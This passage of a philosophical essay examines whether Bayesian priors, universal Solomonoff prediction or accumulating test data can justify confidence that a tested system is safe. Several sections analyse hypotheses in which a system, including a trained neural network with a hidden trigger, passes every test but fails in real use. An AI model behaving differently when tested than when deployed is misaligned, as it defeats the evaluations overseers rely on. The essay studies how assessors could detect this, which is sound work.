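Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, avoided this difficulty by weakening two requirements to admit more hypotheses. First, a hypothesis need only be semi-computable, which means that a program can produce rising estimates that approach each probability from below, but these estimates need not come with a bound on their error. Second, it need only be a semi-measure, which means that the probabilities of the two possible continuations of a record may add up to less than the probability of the record itself. The missing probability corresponds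 to programs that print the record and then print nothing more.

The theory of computable functions uses a similar step. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions *f*₁, *f*₂, … that always return a number. Then *g*(*n*) = *f*ₙ(*n*) + 1 would also be computable and always return a number, but it would differ from every function on the list, a contradiction. If the list may also include functions that sometimes return nothing, the contradiction disappears, because *g*(*n*) can be undefined wherever *f*ₙ(*n*) is.

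A program can list all of Levin's semi-measures. Their weighted mixture is then also semi-computable, so it belongs to the same class. The mixture looks like what Putnam had ruled out, a universal method that meets the same standard of computability as competing methods.

Sterkenburg explains why the mixture's predictions are not semi-computable, even though the probabilities it gives to whole records are. A prediction about the next result is a ratio of two such probabilities, and a better estimate of the denominator can lower the estimated ratio. Jan Leike and Hutter first proved in 2015 that the predictions are not semi-computable, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that again uses a diagonal construction.

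No program can approximate from below the probability that the predictor gives to another pass. Suppose one could. We could then use it to build a sequence of results by adding passes until an estimate for the next pass exceeds 1/2, adding a failure there, and repeating. An estimate always exceeds 1/2 eventually, because any finite sequence followed only by passes is computable. Estimates from below never exceed the true probability, so the predictor gives each of these failures a probability below 1/2. The sequence is computable and contains infinitely many such failures, which contradicts the proof that the predictor converges on every computable sequence.

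This leaves only a series of estimates that eventually settles but can rise and fall along the way. Getting a prediction requires stopping the calculation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it. Without such a rule, we can't carry out the method. Admitting more predictors doesn't help, because the diagonal argument works again at each higher level. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists, and that calling Levin's version close to one would be misleading.

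Defenders answer that an ideal can guide practice even if nobody can reach it. Rathmanner and Hutter compare M to a complete search of every possible game of chess, which no computer will ever perform but good chess programs approximate. They point to practical methods, such as data compressors, that they regard as successful approximations of M. Sterkenburg objects that every computable predictor counts as an approximation of M for some choice of programming language. Every approximation also loses universality, the one property that made M an ideal. A compressor's success is therefore evidence about the assumptions built into it, not about M.

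### What "up to a constant" permits

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. According to the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently, this dependence is limited. For any two universal programming languages A and B, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

K_A(*x*) ≤ K_B(*x*) + *c*

The proof is to put an interpreter for B, written in language A, in front of the shortest B program for *x*. The combination is an A program for *x*, and *c* is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every *x*.

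This theorem, often cited as a reason to treat description length as objective, still allows large differences between priors, because the weights are powers of 2 and a constant number of bits becomes a constant factor in the prior. If changing languages adds 100 bits to the program for one hypothesis and leaves its rival's unchanged, the prior odds change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A constant of 100 bits is not unusually large. Hutter gives a length of 100 as an example of a constant of reasonable size, and he would perhaps accept 2³⁰.

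Tests can overcome such a factor if the hypotheses predict different results. If one hypothesis gives each test a 0.0001 probability of failure and the other gives it 0.01, a run of 1,000 passes provides about 14 bits of evidence for the first, so about 7,000 passes would cancel a difference of 100 bits. If both hypotheses predict that every test will pass, the difference will remain the same however many tests pass.

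Suppose that in an ordinary language "always pass" takes 20 bits and "pass until test 1,000, then fail" takes 120 bits. The prior odds are then 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the reliable system. In a grue-like language with a short word for a result that is a pass up to test 1,000 and a failure afterwards, the delayed failure takes 20 bits. "Always pass" takes 120, because its program has to include an exception at test 1,000. The odds are now 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of delayed failure, and 1,000 passes do not change them. Both languages satisfy the invariance theorem, with interpreters of about 100 bits.

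Sterkenburg points out that the order of choice matters. If we fix two languages and let a record grow, the difference between their description lengths, divided by the length of the record, shrinks to zero. But if we fix the record first and then choose the languages, the difference can be as large as we like. An assessor with 1,000 results already has a fixed record, so the second case applies. Any two predictors of Levin's kind will also disagree forever on some sequences, though not on typical data from a computable source.

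Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. They call this a philosophical nuisance that arises only for machines designed to produce it, and they propose using only "natural" machines. One possible test is whether a machine has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. But they acknowledge that no reference machine has been agreed on, and that picking the most natural one would be circular.

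Their other reply, which Hutter also gives, is to put everything we already know in front of the test record. The combined string is so long that the choice among reasonable languages should matter much less. This helps if the extra knowledge is relevant to the question, as a long history of similar systems in use would be. But "reasonable" still excludes a language in which things change after today, even though such a language fits all of our past knowledge as well as ours does.

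Excluding grue-like languages is sensible, but it requires a judgement about which patterns are likely to continue, and the universal prior was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) makes this point precise using a theorem of Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter. The theorem shows that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the weights in a mixture over Levin's class, provided the weights are effectively calculable. The choice of prior is therefore still free, but it is made by choosing a language. Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective machine but later accepted that the choice is subjective and expresses prior information.

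### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. It is easy to defend as practical advice, since simple hypotheses are easier to use. It is harder to show that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, or at least that preferring them leads to the truth. Many writers suggest that Solomonoff's theory proves this, because his predictors favour records with short descriptions and converge on the truth whenever the source is computable. On this argument, a preference for simplicity leads to the truth in essentially every case.

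Sterkenburg objects that the proof of convergence does not depend on the preference for short programs. It needs only a positive weight on the true hypothesis. If that weight is *w*, the total expected error is at most −log₂ *w*, however the weight was chosen. We could give "always pass" a weight of 2⁻¹²⁰ and the delayed failure 2⁻²⁰, and the same theorem would guarantee convergence. The argument therefore shows that a predictor that assumes a computable source is reliable if the source is computable, but it gives no reason to prefer simple hypotheses.

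A weak preference for simplicity is unavoidable. There are infinitely many hypotheses and their weights cannot add up to more than 1, so all but finitely many must have very small weights. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so sufficiently long programs must get little weight. But this is true in every language and for every prior over these hypotheses, and it does not determine which of two particular hypotheses should get more weight.

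Rathmanner and Hutter also derive the preference for short programs from indifference, by treating all programs of a given length as equally likely. Among 20-bit programs, for example, if the first 5 bits determine the output, the remaining 15 can be anything, so 2¹⁵ programs print the same thing. If the first 10 bits are needed, only 2¹⁰ programs do. The output that needs 5 bits is therefore 32 times as probable. They regard this argument as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor.

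The calculation is correct, but it spreads credence evenly over programs in a chosen language, and spreading it evenly over a different list would give different answers, as it did for the cubes. Sterkenburg adds that replacing the coin tosses with almost any other computable way of generating random input leads to the same class of predictors, although short programs then no longer correspond to high probability.

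The strongest argument for the universal prior is about how fast it learns. The bound on its total error is proportional to the length of the true source's program. Hutter shows that no other prior with a short program can improve on this bound by more than a constant, and that for most sources, errors in proportion to that length are unavoidable. So someone who has to predict in many unknown environments, and can recover from mistakes, has a good reason to use this kind of prior. But the constant depends on the programming language, and it can be larger than the difference in program length between two hypotheses about a tested system.

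Rathmanner and Hutter finally appeal to experience, arguing that the world is full of structure and that everyone relies on simplicity whether they admit it or not. This is a fair reply to someone who treats all possible records as equally likely, but it does not answer Hume's problem of induction.

### Delayed failures under the universal prior

The guarantees for M limit its total error over an endless series, but not its error on any particular result, and Hutter says they guarantee nothing about the next one. Suppose the true hypothesis has a 30-bit program and predicts 1,000 passes followed by a failure. After those passes, the theorem allows M to give the failure a probability as low as 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. M will learn from the failure, but that is too late if the failure is catastrophic.

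Rathmanner and Hutter describe a sharper bound on future errors, which depends mainly on how many more bits it takes to specify the source once we have the record. If the future resembles the past, it takes few more bits and few errors remain. They note that the record hardly helps if the future is very different.

Hutter also calculates the probability M assigns to a sudden change. After a long run of identical results, the probability that result number *n* breaks the pattern is 2 to the power −K(*n*), within a constant factor, where K(*n*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *n*. For most values of *n* this is at most 1/*n*, so the probability of a change usually falls as the run continues, but it rises at numbers with short descriptions. For example, M assigns more probability to a change at result 2²⁰ (1,048,576) than at a typical number of about that size. Hutter admits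 that this looks odd but compares it to the software failures people expected on 1 January 2000. The probabilities have a finite sum, which limits the number of these peaks.

The universal prior gives delayed failures more weight when a shorter program can describe the trigger, and some of the most worrying triggers have short descriptions. If the record also describes the conditions of each use, "fail whenever the use is not a test" needs no number to specify when failures begin. Clean tests cannot reduce this hypothesis's weight relative to "always pass", because both predict that every test will pass.

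### Simplicity bias in neural networks

Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 paper by Chris Mingard and colleagues, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, on whether neural networks, the trained systems behind most current AI, prefer simplicity. They studied small networks that learn functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Setting a network's parameters at random, before any training, produces some functions far more often than others. A function's frequency fell as its complexity rose, roughly following 2 to the power −K̃, where K̃ is a measure of complexity based on a standard compression algorithm. Mingard and colleagues suggest that if real data are simple in the same way, this preference would help explain why networks do well on cases outside their training data. They also note a resemblance to Solomonoff induction.

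Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but the link to Solomonoff unhelpful. The compression algorithm is one computable measure of simplicity among many, and the experiments show a particular inductive bias, not an approximation to a universal one. Researchers still have to find out which kinds of data this bias suits.

A bias of this kind could lower an assessor's credence that training has produced a network with an elaborate hidden trigger, but it gives much less protection against a simple one. Two functions that agree on all the training and test data fit those data equally well, so the bias's success on the data so far does not favour either. If they differ only in how they treat cases unlike the tests, the bias favours the one without the trigger by an amount that depends on the trigger's extra length. A trigger that adds 10 bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 against delayed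 failure. If delayed failure means failing on every real use, the trigger must add at least 14 bits for the chance of failure on the next use to be below 1 in 10,000. The assessor also needs a reason to measure length in the chosen description language.

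## Whether enough data make the prior irrelevant

If neither symmetry nor simplicity fixes the prior, a Bayesian can still hope that the choice will stop mattering once there is enough data. Belot (2017), in *Objectivity and Bias*, calls it natural to think that a bias is acceptable so long as it disappears in the long run. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage used this idea to defend personal priors against the charge that they were too subjective for science. His result, as Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) recount it in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, concerns a finite group of people who all give some credence to each hypothesis on a finite list and share a growing random sample. With probability approaching 1, they will all concentrate their credence on the true hypothesis. Later theorems cover far more hypotheses and do not need random samples.

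### Convergence to the truth

Imagine that testing continues forever and produces an endless series of passes and failures. Let H be any hypothesis that the whole series would settle, such as "the proportion of failures tends to a value below 0.001". The assessor updates by conditionalisation and has countably additive credences, which means that the credence in an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of the credences in each. Then

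P(as *n* grows, P(H | first *n* results) tends to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false) = 1

*Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) takes this result from a 1953 book by Joseph Doob. The result is closely related to Lévy's zero-one law. The proof uses the fact that an assessor's present credence equals the credence they expect, on average, to have after the next result. The credence therefore converges, except on series with a total probability of 0. Its limit is the right answer because a long enough finite record can approximate the endless series as closely as we like.

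The outer P in the formula is the assessor's own prior. An assessor who starts certain that the failure probability is 0.0001 will remain certain after any record, even one in which half the tests fail. The theorem still holds for this assessor, because their prior gives probability 0 to every series that would prove them wrong.

Even an assessor who follows Laplace and spreads credence evenly over the possible values of the failure probability can stay wrong however much data they collect. If the system never fails, their estimate of the failure probability approaches zero, but they remain certain that the system will eventually fail, because the uniform prior gives zero credence to it never failing.

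Gong and colleagues call a series deceptive for a hypothesis if the assessor's credence tends to certainty in the wrong answer. For example, an assessor who treats an endless series of results as exchangeable is certain that the proportion of failures will settle on a fixed value. Suppose passes and failures come in alternating blocks, each ten times as long as the last. The proportion of failures then swings between about 9% and 91% forever, but the assessor stays certain that it will settle.

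### Merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two assessors who see the same results will each give probability 1 to their credences converging, if both have countably additive credences and agree on which events have probability 0. Converging here means that the total variation distance, the largest difference between their credences in any event, shrinks to zero. This includes events concerning the next result, the next million results and the long run.

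Agreement on what has probability 0 is a demanding condition. Compare Laplace's assessor with one who uses Haldane's prior, which puts half the credence on "the system never fails" and spreads the rest evenly. A single failure would refute "never fails", and the two would have identical credences from then on. Laplace's assessor is sure that a failure will come and that their credences will therefore merge. The other assessor thinks it at least as likely as not that no failure ever comes. If none does, Laplace's assessor keeps a credence of 0 in "never fails" while the other's approaches 1. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states the general rule. If one assessor gives positive probability to everything that a second considers possible, the second can be certain that their credences will merge. Both can be certain only if each gives positive probability to everything that the other does.

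These two assessors do come to agree about the next use, since the chance of failure each assigns to it tends to zero. *Compatible Measures and Merging* studies a weaker kind of merging, which concerns only the near future and doesn't require agreement on what has probability 0. This kind of merging is less useful to someone who will rely on the system for a long time. After a million passes, Laplace's assessor puts the chance of a failure in the next million uses at 1/2, and the other puts it at about 1 in 2 million.

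A newer version of the theorem doesn't judge success by the assessors' own priors. Vovk proves in *Convergence of opinions* (2023) that either two people's forecasts converge or at least one of the forecasters is discredited. Roughly, a forecaster is discredited if someone could become rich without limit by betting at the forecaster's odds, never risking more than an initial stake. Suppose a system never fails, and a gambler starts with $1 and bets all their money on a pass each time, at the odds that Laplace's assessor considers fair. The gambler has $1,001 after 1,000 passes and about $1 million after a million. These winnings grow without limit, so Laplace's assessor is discredited. But only observed results can discredit a forecaster, and a poor record may take a long time to show.

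### How many tests it takes

Convergence and merging theorems give no deadline. For two hypotheses with constant failure probabilities and independent tests, we can calculate one from Bayes' rule. Each pass multiplies the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis by (1 − *p*-safer)/(1 − *p*-worse). The number of passes needed to reach even odds is therefore

*n* = ln(prior odds against the safer hypothesis) / ln[(1 − *p*-safer)/(1 − *p*-worse)]

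Suppose the prior odds are a million to one against the safer hypothesis, and the two hypotheses give failure probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.01 per test. The natural log of the prior odds is 13.8, and each test without a failure adds 0.00995 to the log odds in favor of the safer hypothesis, so the assessor needs about 1,390 such tests to reach even odds. If the failure probabilities are one in ten million and one in a million, each test adds only 0.0000009, and the assessor needs about 15 million.

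| Failure probabilities compared | Passes needed from 1,000 to 1 against | From a million to 1 | From a trillion to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 and 0.01 | 690 | 1,390 | 2,780 |
| 0.0001 and 0.001 | 7,700 | 15,300 | 30,700 |
| One in ten million and one in a million | 7.7 million | 15 million | 31 million |

Squaring the prior odds only doubles the number of tests needed, so an extreme prior delays agreement less than one might expect. Low failure probabilities cause much longer delays. At one test a minute, 15 million tests take 29 years. From the same million-to-one starting point, distinguishing a rate of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, the figure for civil aircraft, from 10⁻⁸ would take about 1.5 billion hours of flying.

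An assessor who sees a failure needs more passes than one with a perfect record to reach the same odds. If the two hypotheses are failure rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100, a single failure multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 100, and cancelling it takes about 460 further passes. If the rates are one in ten million and one in a million, a failure multiplies the odds by only 10, but cancelling it takes about 2.6 million further passes.

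Even if any two assessors in a group would eventually come to agree closely, there may be no amount of data after which the whole group does. Suppose everyone starts with a credence between one in a million and 999,999 in a million that the failure probability is 0.0001 and not 0.01. After about 1,850 passes, all of them will be at least 99% confident in 0.0001. But if the group includes everyone whose credence is strictly between 0 and 1, some members will still be almost certain of 0.01 after any number of passes. Cisewski and colleagues summarise general results on this by Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld. If everyone's prior is a mixture of the same finitely many priors, and those priors agree on what has probability 0, the whole group comes to agree together. For larger sets of priors the guarantee weakens, and for some it disappears.

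It matters whether the priors or the amount of data is fixed first, as it does when choosing a programming language for a universal prior. The theorems fix the priors and then let the data grow, but someone deciding whether to approve a system has only a fixed number of results.

### Differences outside the tested conditions

Even an endless series of tests cannot settle some questions. In Belot's example, someone tries to work out from a fair coin's record of heads and tails whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Any given record is equally probable under all three hypotheses, so credences in them never change. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

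Test data alone likewise cannot distinguish a system that never fails from one that passes every test and fails in use. Suppose two assessors start with credences of 0.001 and 0.5 in the second hypothesis and give the rest to the first. They will keep those credences however many tests the system passes. This is consistent with Doob's theorem, which covers only hypotheses that the observed series would settle if it continued forever, and with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because the two assessors already agree completely about future tests.

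If the series also includes results from real use, both theorems apply again. But the assessors must then use the system to learn whether it fails in use, and their prior still determines whether they think it is safe enough to start.

### Priors that miss the truth

Doob's theorem leaves open how large the set of exceptions is by any standard other than the assessor's prior. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reviews the statistician David Freedman's results on this question from the 1960s. Freedman used a stricter standard of success, called consistency. A prior is consistent at a hypothesis if, whenever that hypothesis gives the true chances, credence will concentrate ever more tightly around it with probability 1. This probability is calculated from the true chances, not the prior.

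For independent tests with finitely many possible results, a prior is consistent at a hypothesis exactly when it gives positive credence to every neighbourhood of that hypothesis, however small. The uniform and Jeffreys priors do this for every failure probability from 0 to 1, so under either one, credence will concentrate around the true value as data accumulate. The log-uniform prior that starts at one in a billion does this only for failure probabilities from that value upwards. If the true failure probability is one in ten billion, no amount of data will lead to any credence in values near it under this prior.

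Even a large amount of data may not make the prior irrelevant when there are infinitely many possible results, as there might be if testers assign each failure a cause from an open-ended list. Freedman showed in 1963 that for any two hypotheses there is a prior that gives positive credence to every neighbourhood of the first, but leads an assessor to the second when the first is true. This is possible because two hypotheses count as neighbours if they nearly agree about the common results, even if they differ greatly about rare ones. A prior can favour neighbours of the truth that make the rare results far too improbable, and each rare result that occurs then counts heavily against those neighbours.

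In 1965 Freedman showed that most priors, in a topological sense of "most", are like this. They give positive credence to every neighbourhood but are consistent at only a negligible set of hypotheses. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman found failures in a more ordinary problem, estimating a central value from measurements whose errors have an unknown symmetric distribution. With some natural-looking priors, credence can concentrate near wrong values however many measurements are taken.

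Belot stresses that consistent priors exist for Freedman's problem. He reports a rule of thumb among statisticians that a prior that rules nothing out is usually enough for consistency when a model has a fixed, finite number of unknowns, but not when it has infinitely many. In larger models, the known conditions for consistency often place stricter requirements on how a prior spreads credence. So in large hypothesis spaces, an assessor has to choose the prior carefully to get the convergence that was supposed to make the choice unimportant.

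### Belot's orgulity argument

Belot argues that Bayesians must be certain of success even at tasks where, in one sense, they would normally fail. His argument concerns questions about an endless series that no finite record can settle, such as whether test failures will eventually stop for good. After any record, every later result could be a pass, or failures could keep recurring.

Belot calls a prior open-minded about such a question if, after any finite record, some continuation would raise the credence in "yes" to at least 1/2 and another would lower it below 1/2. Suppose an assessor gives credence 1/2 to a permanent fault that makes each use fail with probability 0.01, and 1/2 to the same fault with a 0.001 chance, before each use, of disappearing for good. This prior is open-minded because a long enough run of passes always makes it more likely than not that the fault has gone, and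 another failure always reverses that.

Belot shows that for any open-minded prior, some series of results makes the credence keep crossing 1/2 forever. In the example, failures at tests 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and so on have this effect. Just before test 2,000, the assessor is 99.9% confident that failures will stop for good, and just after it, the credence is 12%. Just before test 4,000, the assessor is almost certain again, and then the credence falls to 2%. Failures never stop in this series, but the assessor never settles on that conclusion.

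Series like this are also typical in the topological sense. We can picture this as a game in which two people take turns extending a record by as many results as they like. A set of series is typical if the second player can always force the finished series into it. Whatever the first player does, the second player can keep this assessor changing their mind by adding, on every turn, enough passes to lift the credence above 1/2 and then one failure.

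By Doob's theorem, though, the assessor must give probability 0 to the set of series on which they fail to converge. Belot's last premise is that a reasonable person facing such a problem may think there is some chance of failing. Bayesians with countably additive credences cannot think this, so he concludes that their theory forbids reasonable modesty.

Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many series, however the record begins, and that changing a prior to fix some of these failures creates others. Non-Bayesian methods fail on such problems too, but people who use them, unlike Bayesians, don't have to be certain that they will succeed.

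### Replies to Belot

The most practical reply to Belot's worry comes from Huttegger (2015), who argues in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that it largely goes away if convergence means learning from a large but finite number of observations. After any finite number of tests, an assessor can acknowledge a real chance of error. In the example, an assessor who supposes that the fault will disappear still gives a 37% chance that it lasts beyond test 1,000. This is the right way to read the theorem for testing, where every series is finite, but the 37% still comes from the assessor's prior.

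Cisewski and colleagues argue against using topology to judge whether a prior is modest. Series in which the proportion of failures settles to a limit are topologically negligible. In topologically typical series, the proportion keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 forever. If rational credence had to follow topological size, everyone would have to be certain of this oscillation before seeing any data, and no data could change their minds. Cisewski and colleagues instead propose judging modesty by how many rival opinions an assessor could come to agree with through shared evidence. An assessor can increase that number by mixing a little of each rival's prior into their own, which removes disagreements about what has probability 0.

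Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think this misreads Belot. His argument requires only that doubt about convergence is sometimes permissible, and he never says that credence must always follow topology. They are right about his wording, and the weaker claim is harder to refute. But they also sympathise with people who deny that topology bears on rational belief at all, and say a convincing version of Belot's argument would have to explain when and why it does.

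Brian Weatherson accepted in 2015 that Belot's argument works against assessors with a single precise prior, but argued that it does not extend neatly to those who use a set of priors. Each prior in the set still gives probability 0 to the cases where it fails, but another prior in the set may give some credence to the series with failures at tests 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on.

Elga (2016), in *Bayesian humility*, drops countable additivity, which Savage and de Finetti never required. Without it, Doob's theorem no longer holds in general, and assessors may doubt that they will converge to the truth. His example is a coin that behaves in every finite run as if it landed heads 10% of the time, although its long-run frequency of heads is 90%, or the other way round. An assessor who sees about 10% heads becomes confident that the long-run frequency is 90%. If the frequency in fact tends to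 10%, the assessor still gets ever closer to certainty that it is 90%.

Without countable additivity, an assessor could give credence 1/2 to an eventual breakdown but credence 0 to a breakdown by test 1,000, by test 1,000,000 or by any other test. No clean record would lower that 1/2. Countable additivity requires the credence in an eventual breakdown to equal the sum of the credences in a breakdown at each particular test, so a long enough clean record does lower it, unless the assessor was certain of a breakdown from the start. Cisewski and colleagues make a related criticism of Elga's coin, which leaves the assessor always certain that its behaviour has yet to change. They also describe a variant in which two such coins behave identically in every finite run, so the credences in them stay at 1/2 forever.

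Nielsen and Stewart extend Elga's reply. They prove that an assessor who gives up countable additivity can assign positive probability to every topologically typical set of failures without changing any credence about finite records. Gong and colleagues reply that such credences are deceptive and not modest. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's constructions, an assessor can start with, for example, credence 0.3 that the proportion of failures will swing between its extremes forever. On every possible series but one, this credence falls to 0 after finitely many results, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The assessor then makes every later decision as if the hypothesis were certainly false, so the initial 30% chance of being deceived does not affect anything they do.

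Gong and colleagues are persuasive on this point, because an admission of fallibility that never affects a decision is of little use. But this does not show that the original certainty of converging was worth much. Belot has not shown that a tested system is likely to produce one of his troublesome series, and topological size gives no reason to expect one. His argument does show that assessors cannot defend a prior by pointing out that, according to that prior, they are certain to reach the truth. Every countably additive prior implies the same certainty, including one that assigns probability 1, before any testing, to a failure probability of 0.0001.

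### Adding hypotheses later

Assessors often think of a hypothesis only after testing has begun. Standard conditionalisation cannot add it then, because a hypothesis left out of the prior has credence 0 and conditionalising never raises it. *Bayesian learning* (de Heide, 2021) examines open-minded Bayesianism, a proposal by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn that lets assessors add new hypotheses. The name is unrelated to Belot's open-minded priors.

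In what Wenmackers and Romeijn call the vocal version, the assessor starts with explicit hypotheses and a catch-all for everything nobody has thought of yet. The catch-all's prior is an unspecified symbol, τ. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the assessor moves part of τ to it. The catch-all's likelihood is also unspecified, since nobody can say how probable the data are under unstated hypotheses, so the posteriors contain unknown quantities too.

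The silent version avoids these symbols by making every credence conditional on the current list containing the true hypothesis. When the assessor adds a new hypothesis, they give it any credence *p* between 0 and 1 and multiply the others by 1 − *p*.

De Heide shows that the proposed versions lose the guarantee of convergence, even once the true hypothesis is on the list. They can fail to converge if people endlessly propose new hypotheses that fit the existing record too well. Suppose the true failure probability is 0.0001, which is already on the list. Before every test, somebody proposes that the system will fail from that test onwards, and a silent assessor gives each new proposal a credence of 0.1. Each pass refutes the latest proposal, but the assessor's predicted chance of failure on the next test never falls below 10%.

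A hypothesis written after the tests can overtake the true one despite a very small prior, if the old data count as evidence for it. Suppose a system's true failure probability is 0.01 and it fails 10 of 1,000 tests. The true hypothesis gives that exact sequence of passes and failures a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. A hypothesis written afterwards to list the same 10 failures gives it a probability of 1. Even if the later hypothesis's prior is only 10⁻²⁰ times that of the true one, its posterior probability is about 21,000 times as high.

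Under De Heide's "forward-looking" rule, the assessor limits the priors available for new hypotheses and treats each new hypothesis as if it had given the old data the same probability as the assessor's own past predictions did, so the hypothesis gains or loses credence only through later results. This restores a version of the guarantee. Once the true hypothesis is on the list, the assessor's predictions converge to the true chances with probability 1 according to that hypothesis.

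The rule also discards some good evidence. If an engineer discovers that all 10 failures happened when a particular memory buffer was full, that is a reason to suspect the buffer immediately, but under the forward-looking rule only new tests can raise the credence of that hypothesis. The guarantee also begins only when somebody proposes the true hypothesis. Until then, an assessor who is 99% confident that a system is safe if the truth is on the current list still has to judge how likely the list is to contain it. If they put that at 90%, their overall credence that the system is safe could be anywhere from 89.1% to 99.1%, depending on how likely they think the system is to be safe if the truth is not on the list.

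## Whether consistent updating justifies the conclusion

More data may not remove a disagreement between priors in time for a decision, but a Bayesian can still argue that the prior never needed justifying. Suppose two assessors, Anna and Peter, read the same report of 1,000 independent tests without a failure. Both believe that the system's failure probability, in testing and in use alike, is either 0.0001 or 0.002. Before the tests, Anna had credence 0.9 in the lower figure and Peter had 0.5. The clean record is 6.7 times as probable under the lower figure, so after conditionalising on it, Anna has credence 0.98 and Peter has 0.87. Approval requires a credence of 0.95, so Anna approves the system and Peter does not. Both have followed the rules of probability, and on one influential view that is all the justification reasoning from data can have.

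### Howson's comparison with deduction

Colin Howson gave the classic defence of this view in *Hume's Problem* (2000). De Canson reconstructs and criticises it in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (2025). Howson compares induction with deduction. If every valve in a batch opens at 5 bar and this valve comes from the batch, then it opens at 5 bar. Logic guarantees that step but doesn't establish whether every valve in the batch does open at 5 bar. In the same way, Howson treats the prior as a premise, the posterior as a conclusion and conditionalisation as the rule that leads from one to the other. The rule can be correct even if the prior is "not justified in any absolute sense".

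On this account, an inductive inference adds nothing to its premises. Before the first test, Anna already had a credence of 0.98 in the lower figure, conditional on the system passing all 1,000 tests. She then learned from the report that it had passed them all. Howson accepts that anyone who wants a substantial conclusion about the world has to start with substantial opinions.

Howson drew on Frank Ramsey, who argued in the 1920s that the laws of probability are laws of consistency for degrees of belief. Ramsey rejected Keynes's theory that a logical relation fixes how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, because he could find no such relation. Leonard Savage later described Bayesianism as containing a model of how experience changes opinion, and remarked that some might call this induction. But Savage also asked a different question, which was what rational basis we have for any belief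 about the unobserved. Howson's approach was distinctive in that he explained how opinions change but declined to say what they are based on.

Ramsey would not have accepted this as a solution. He thought that conditionalisation gives justified credences only if the initial credences are justified, and he considered it meaningless to ask whether they are. The philosophers Samir Okasha and Marc Lange similarly object that the priors lack justification. Howson can reply that they want Anna's conclusion justified, while he offered to justify only how she reached it.

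### De Canson's objection

De Canson argues that even the step from prior to posterior has no justification of its own. Her argument uses Christopher Meacham's distinction between two readings of conditionalisation:

- The wide-scope rule says that it ought to be the case that, if you have this prior, you adopt that posterior when you learn the evidence.
- The narrow-scope rule says that, if you have this prior, you ought to adopt that posterior when you learn the evidence.

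The wide-scope rule prohibits a mismatched combination of prior, evidence and posterior. Anna would break it if she began at 0.9, learned of the 1,000 passes and ended at 0.5. But the rule does not determine whether the fault would lie in her posterior or her prior, so it does not require her to end at 0.98. The narrow-scope rule does, because it takes her prior as given and requires the matching posterior.

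According to the objection, Howson needs the narrow-scope rule because he wants a rule of inference, which has to specify what people should conclude. Under that rule, Anna must discard whatever conflicts with the evidence and keep the rest of her old opinion. But her old opinion has no authority, so there is no reason to require her to stay close to it. Anyone who insists that she does is already endorsing her prior. The rule and the prior therefore need to be justified together, and Howson's attempt to separate them fails.

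The standard arguments for conditionalisation bear this out. According to de Canson, some of the most popular ones support only the wide-scope rule, including the argument that a person who plans to update in any other way can be led into bets that lose whatever happens. The main argument for the narrow-scope rule, which Hilary Greaves and David Wallace published in 2006, is that conditionalising gives the most accurate posterior one can expect, judged by one's own prior. We can check this for Anna and Peter by measuring error as the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the lower figure is correct and 0 if it is not. After 1,000 passes, the expected errors are:

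| Prior used to judge | Expected error of ending at 0.98 | Expected error of ending at 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's (0.9) | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Peter's (0.5) | 0.126 | 0.113 |

Anna has a reason to end at a posterior of 0.98 if she trusts her prior, and Peter has an equally good reason to end at 0.87 if he trusts his. Neither calculation gives a third person any reason to trust Anna's prior more than Peter's.

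De Canson concludes that a Bayesian can either keep conditionalisation and accept that priors need a justification, which orthodox Bayesianism does not supply, or give up conditionalisation as the logic of induction. Ramsey took the second option and looked for belief-forming habits that mostly lead to true beliefs, such as matching credences to observed frequencies.

### Can inquiry start from unjustified opinion?

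A defender of Howson could adopt the wide-scope rule, which arguably fits the comparison with deduction better. Someone who sees that their premises lead to an absurd conclusion may give up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. They are inconsistent only if they believe the premises and deny the conclusion. If conditionalisation works in the same way, it doesn't require endorsing the prior, and the comparison holds. But then Anna's reasoning shows only that her approval is consistent with her prior, and she would be just as consistent if she gave up both.

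A more ambitious defence draws on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, whose ideas de Canson herself uses to make the best case for Howson. Peirce argued that nobody can begin an inquiry by doubting everything, so we have to start with the opinions we have, prejudices included. Phrasing a belief as a question does not give us a reason to investigate it, because inquiry requires "a real and living doubt". The philosopher Isaac Levi developed this into the view that changes of belief need justification but current beliefs do not. He used the term "pedigree epistemology" for the opposite view, that we should check where our present beliefs came from.

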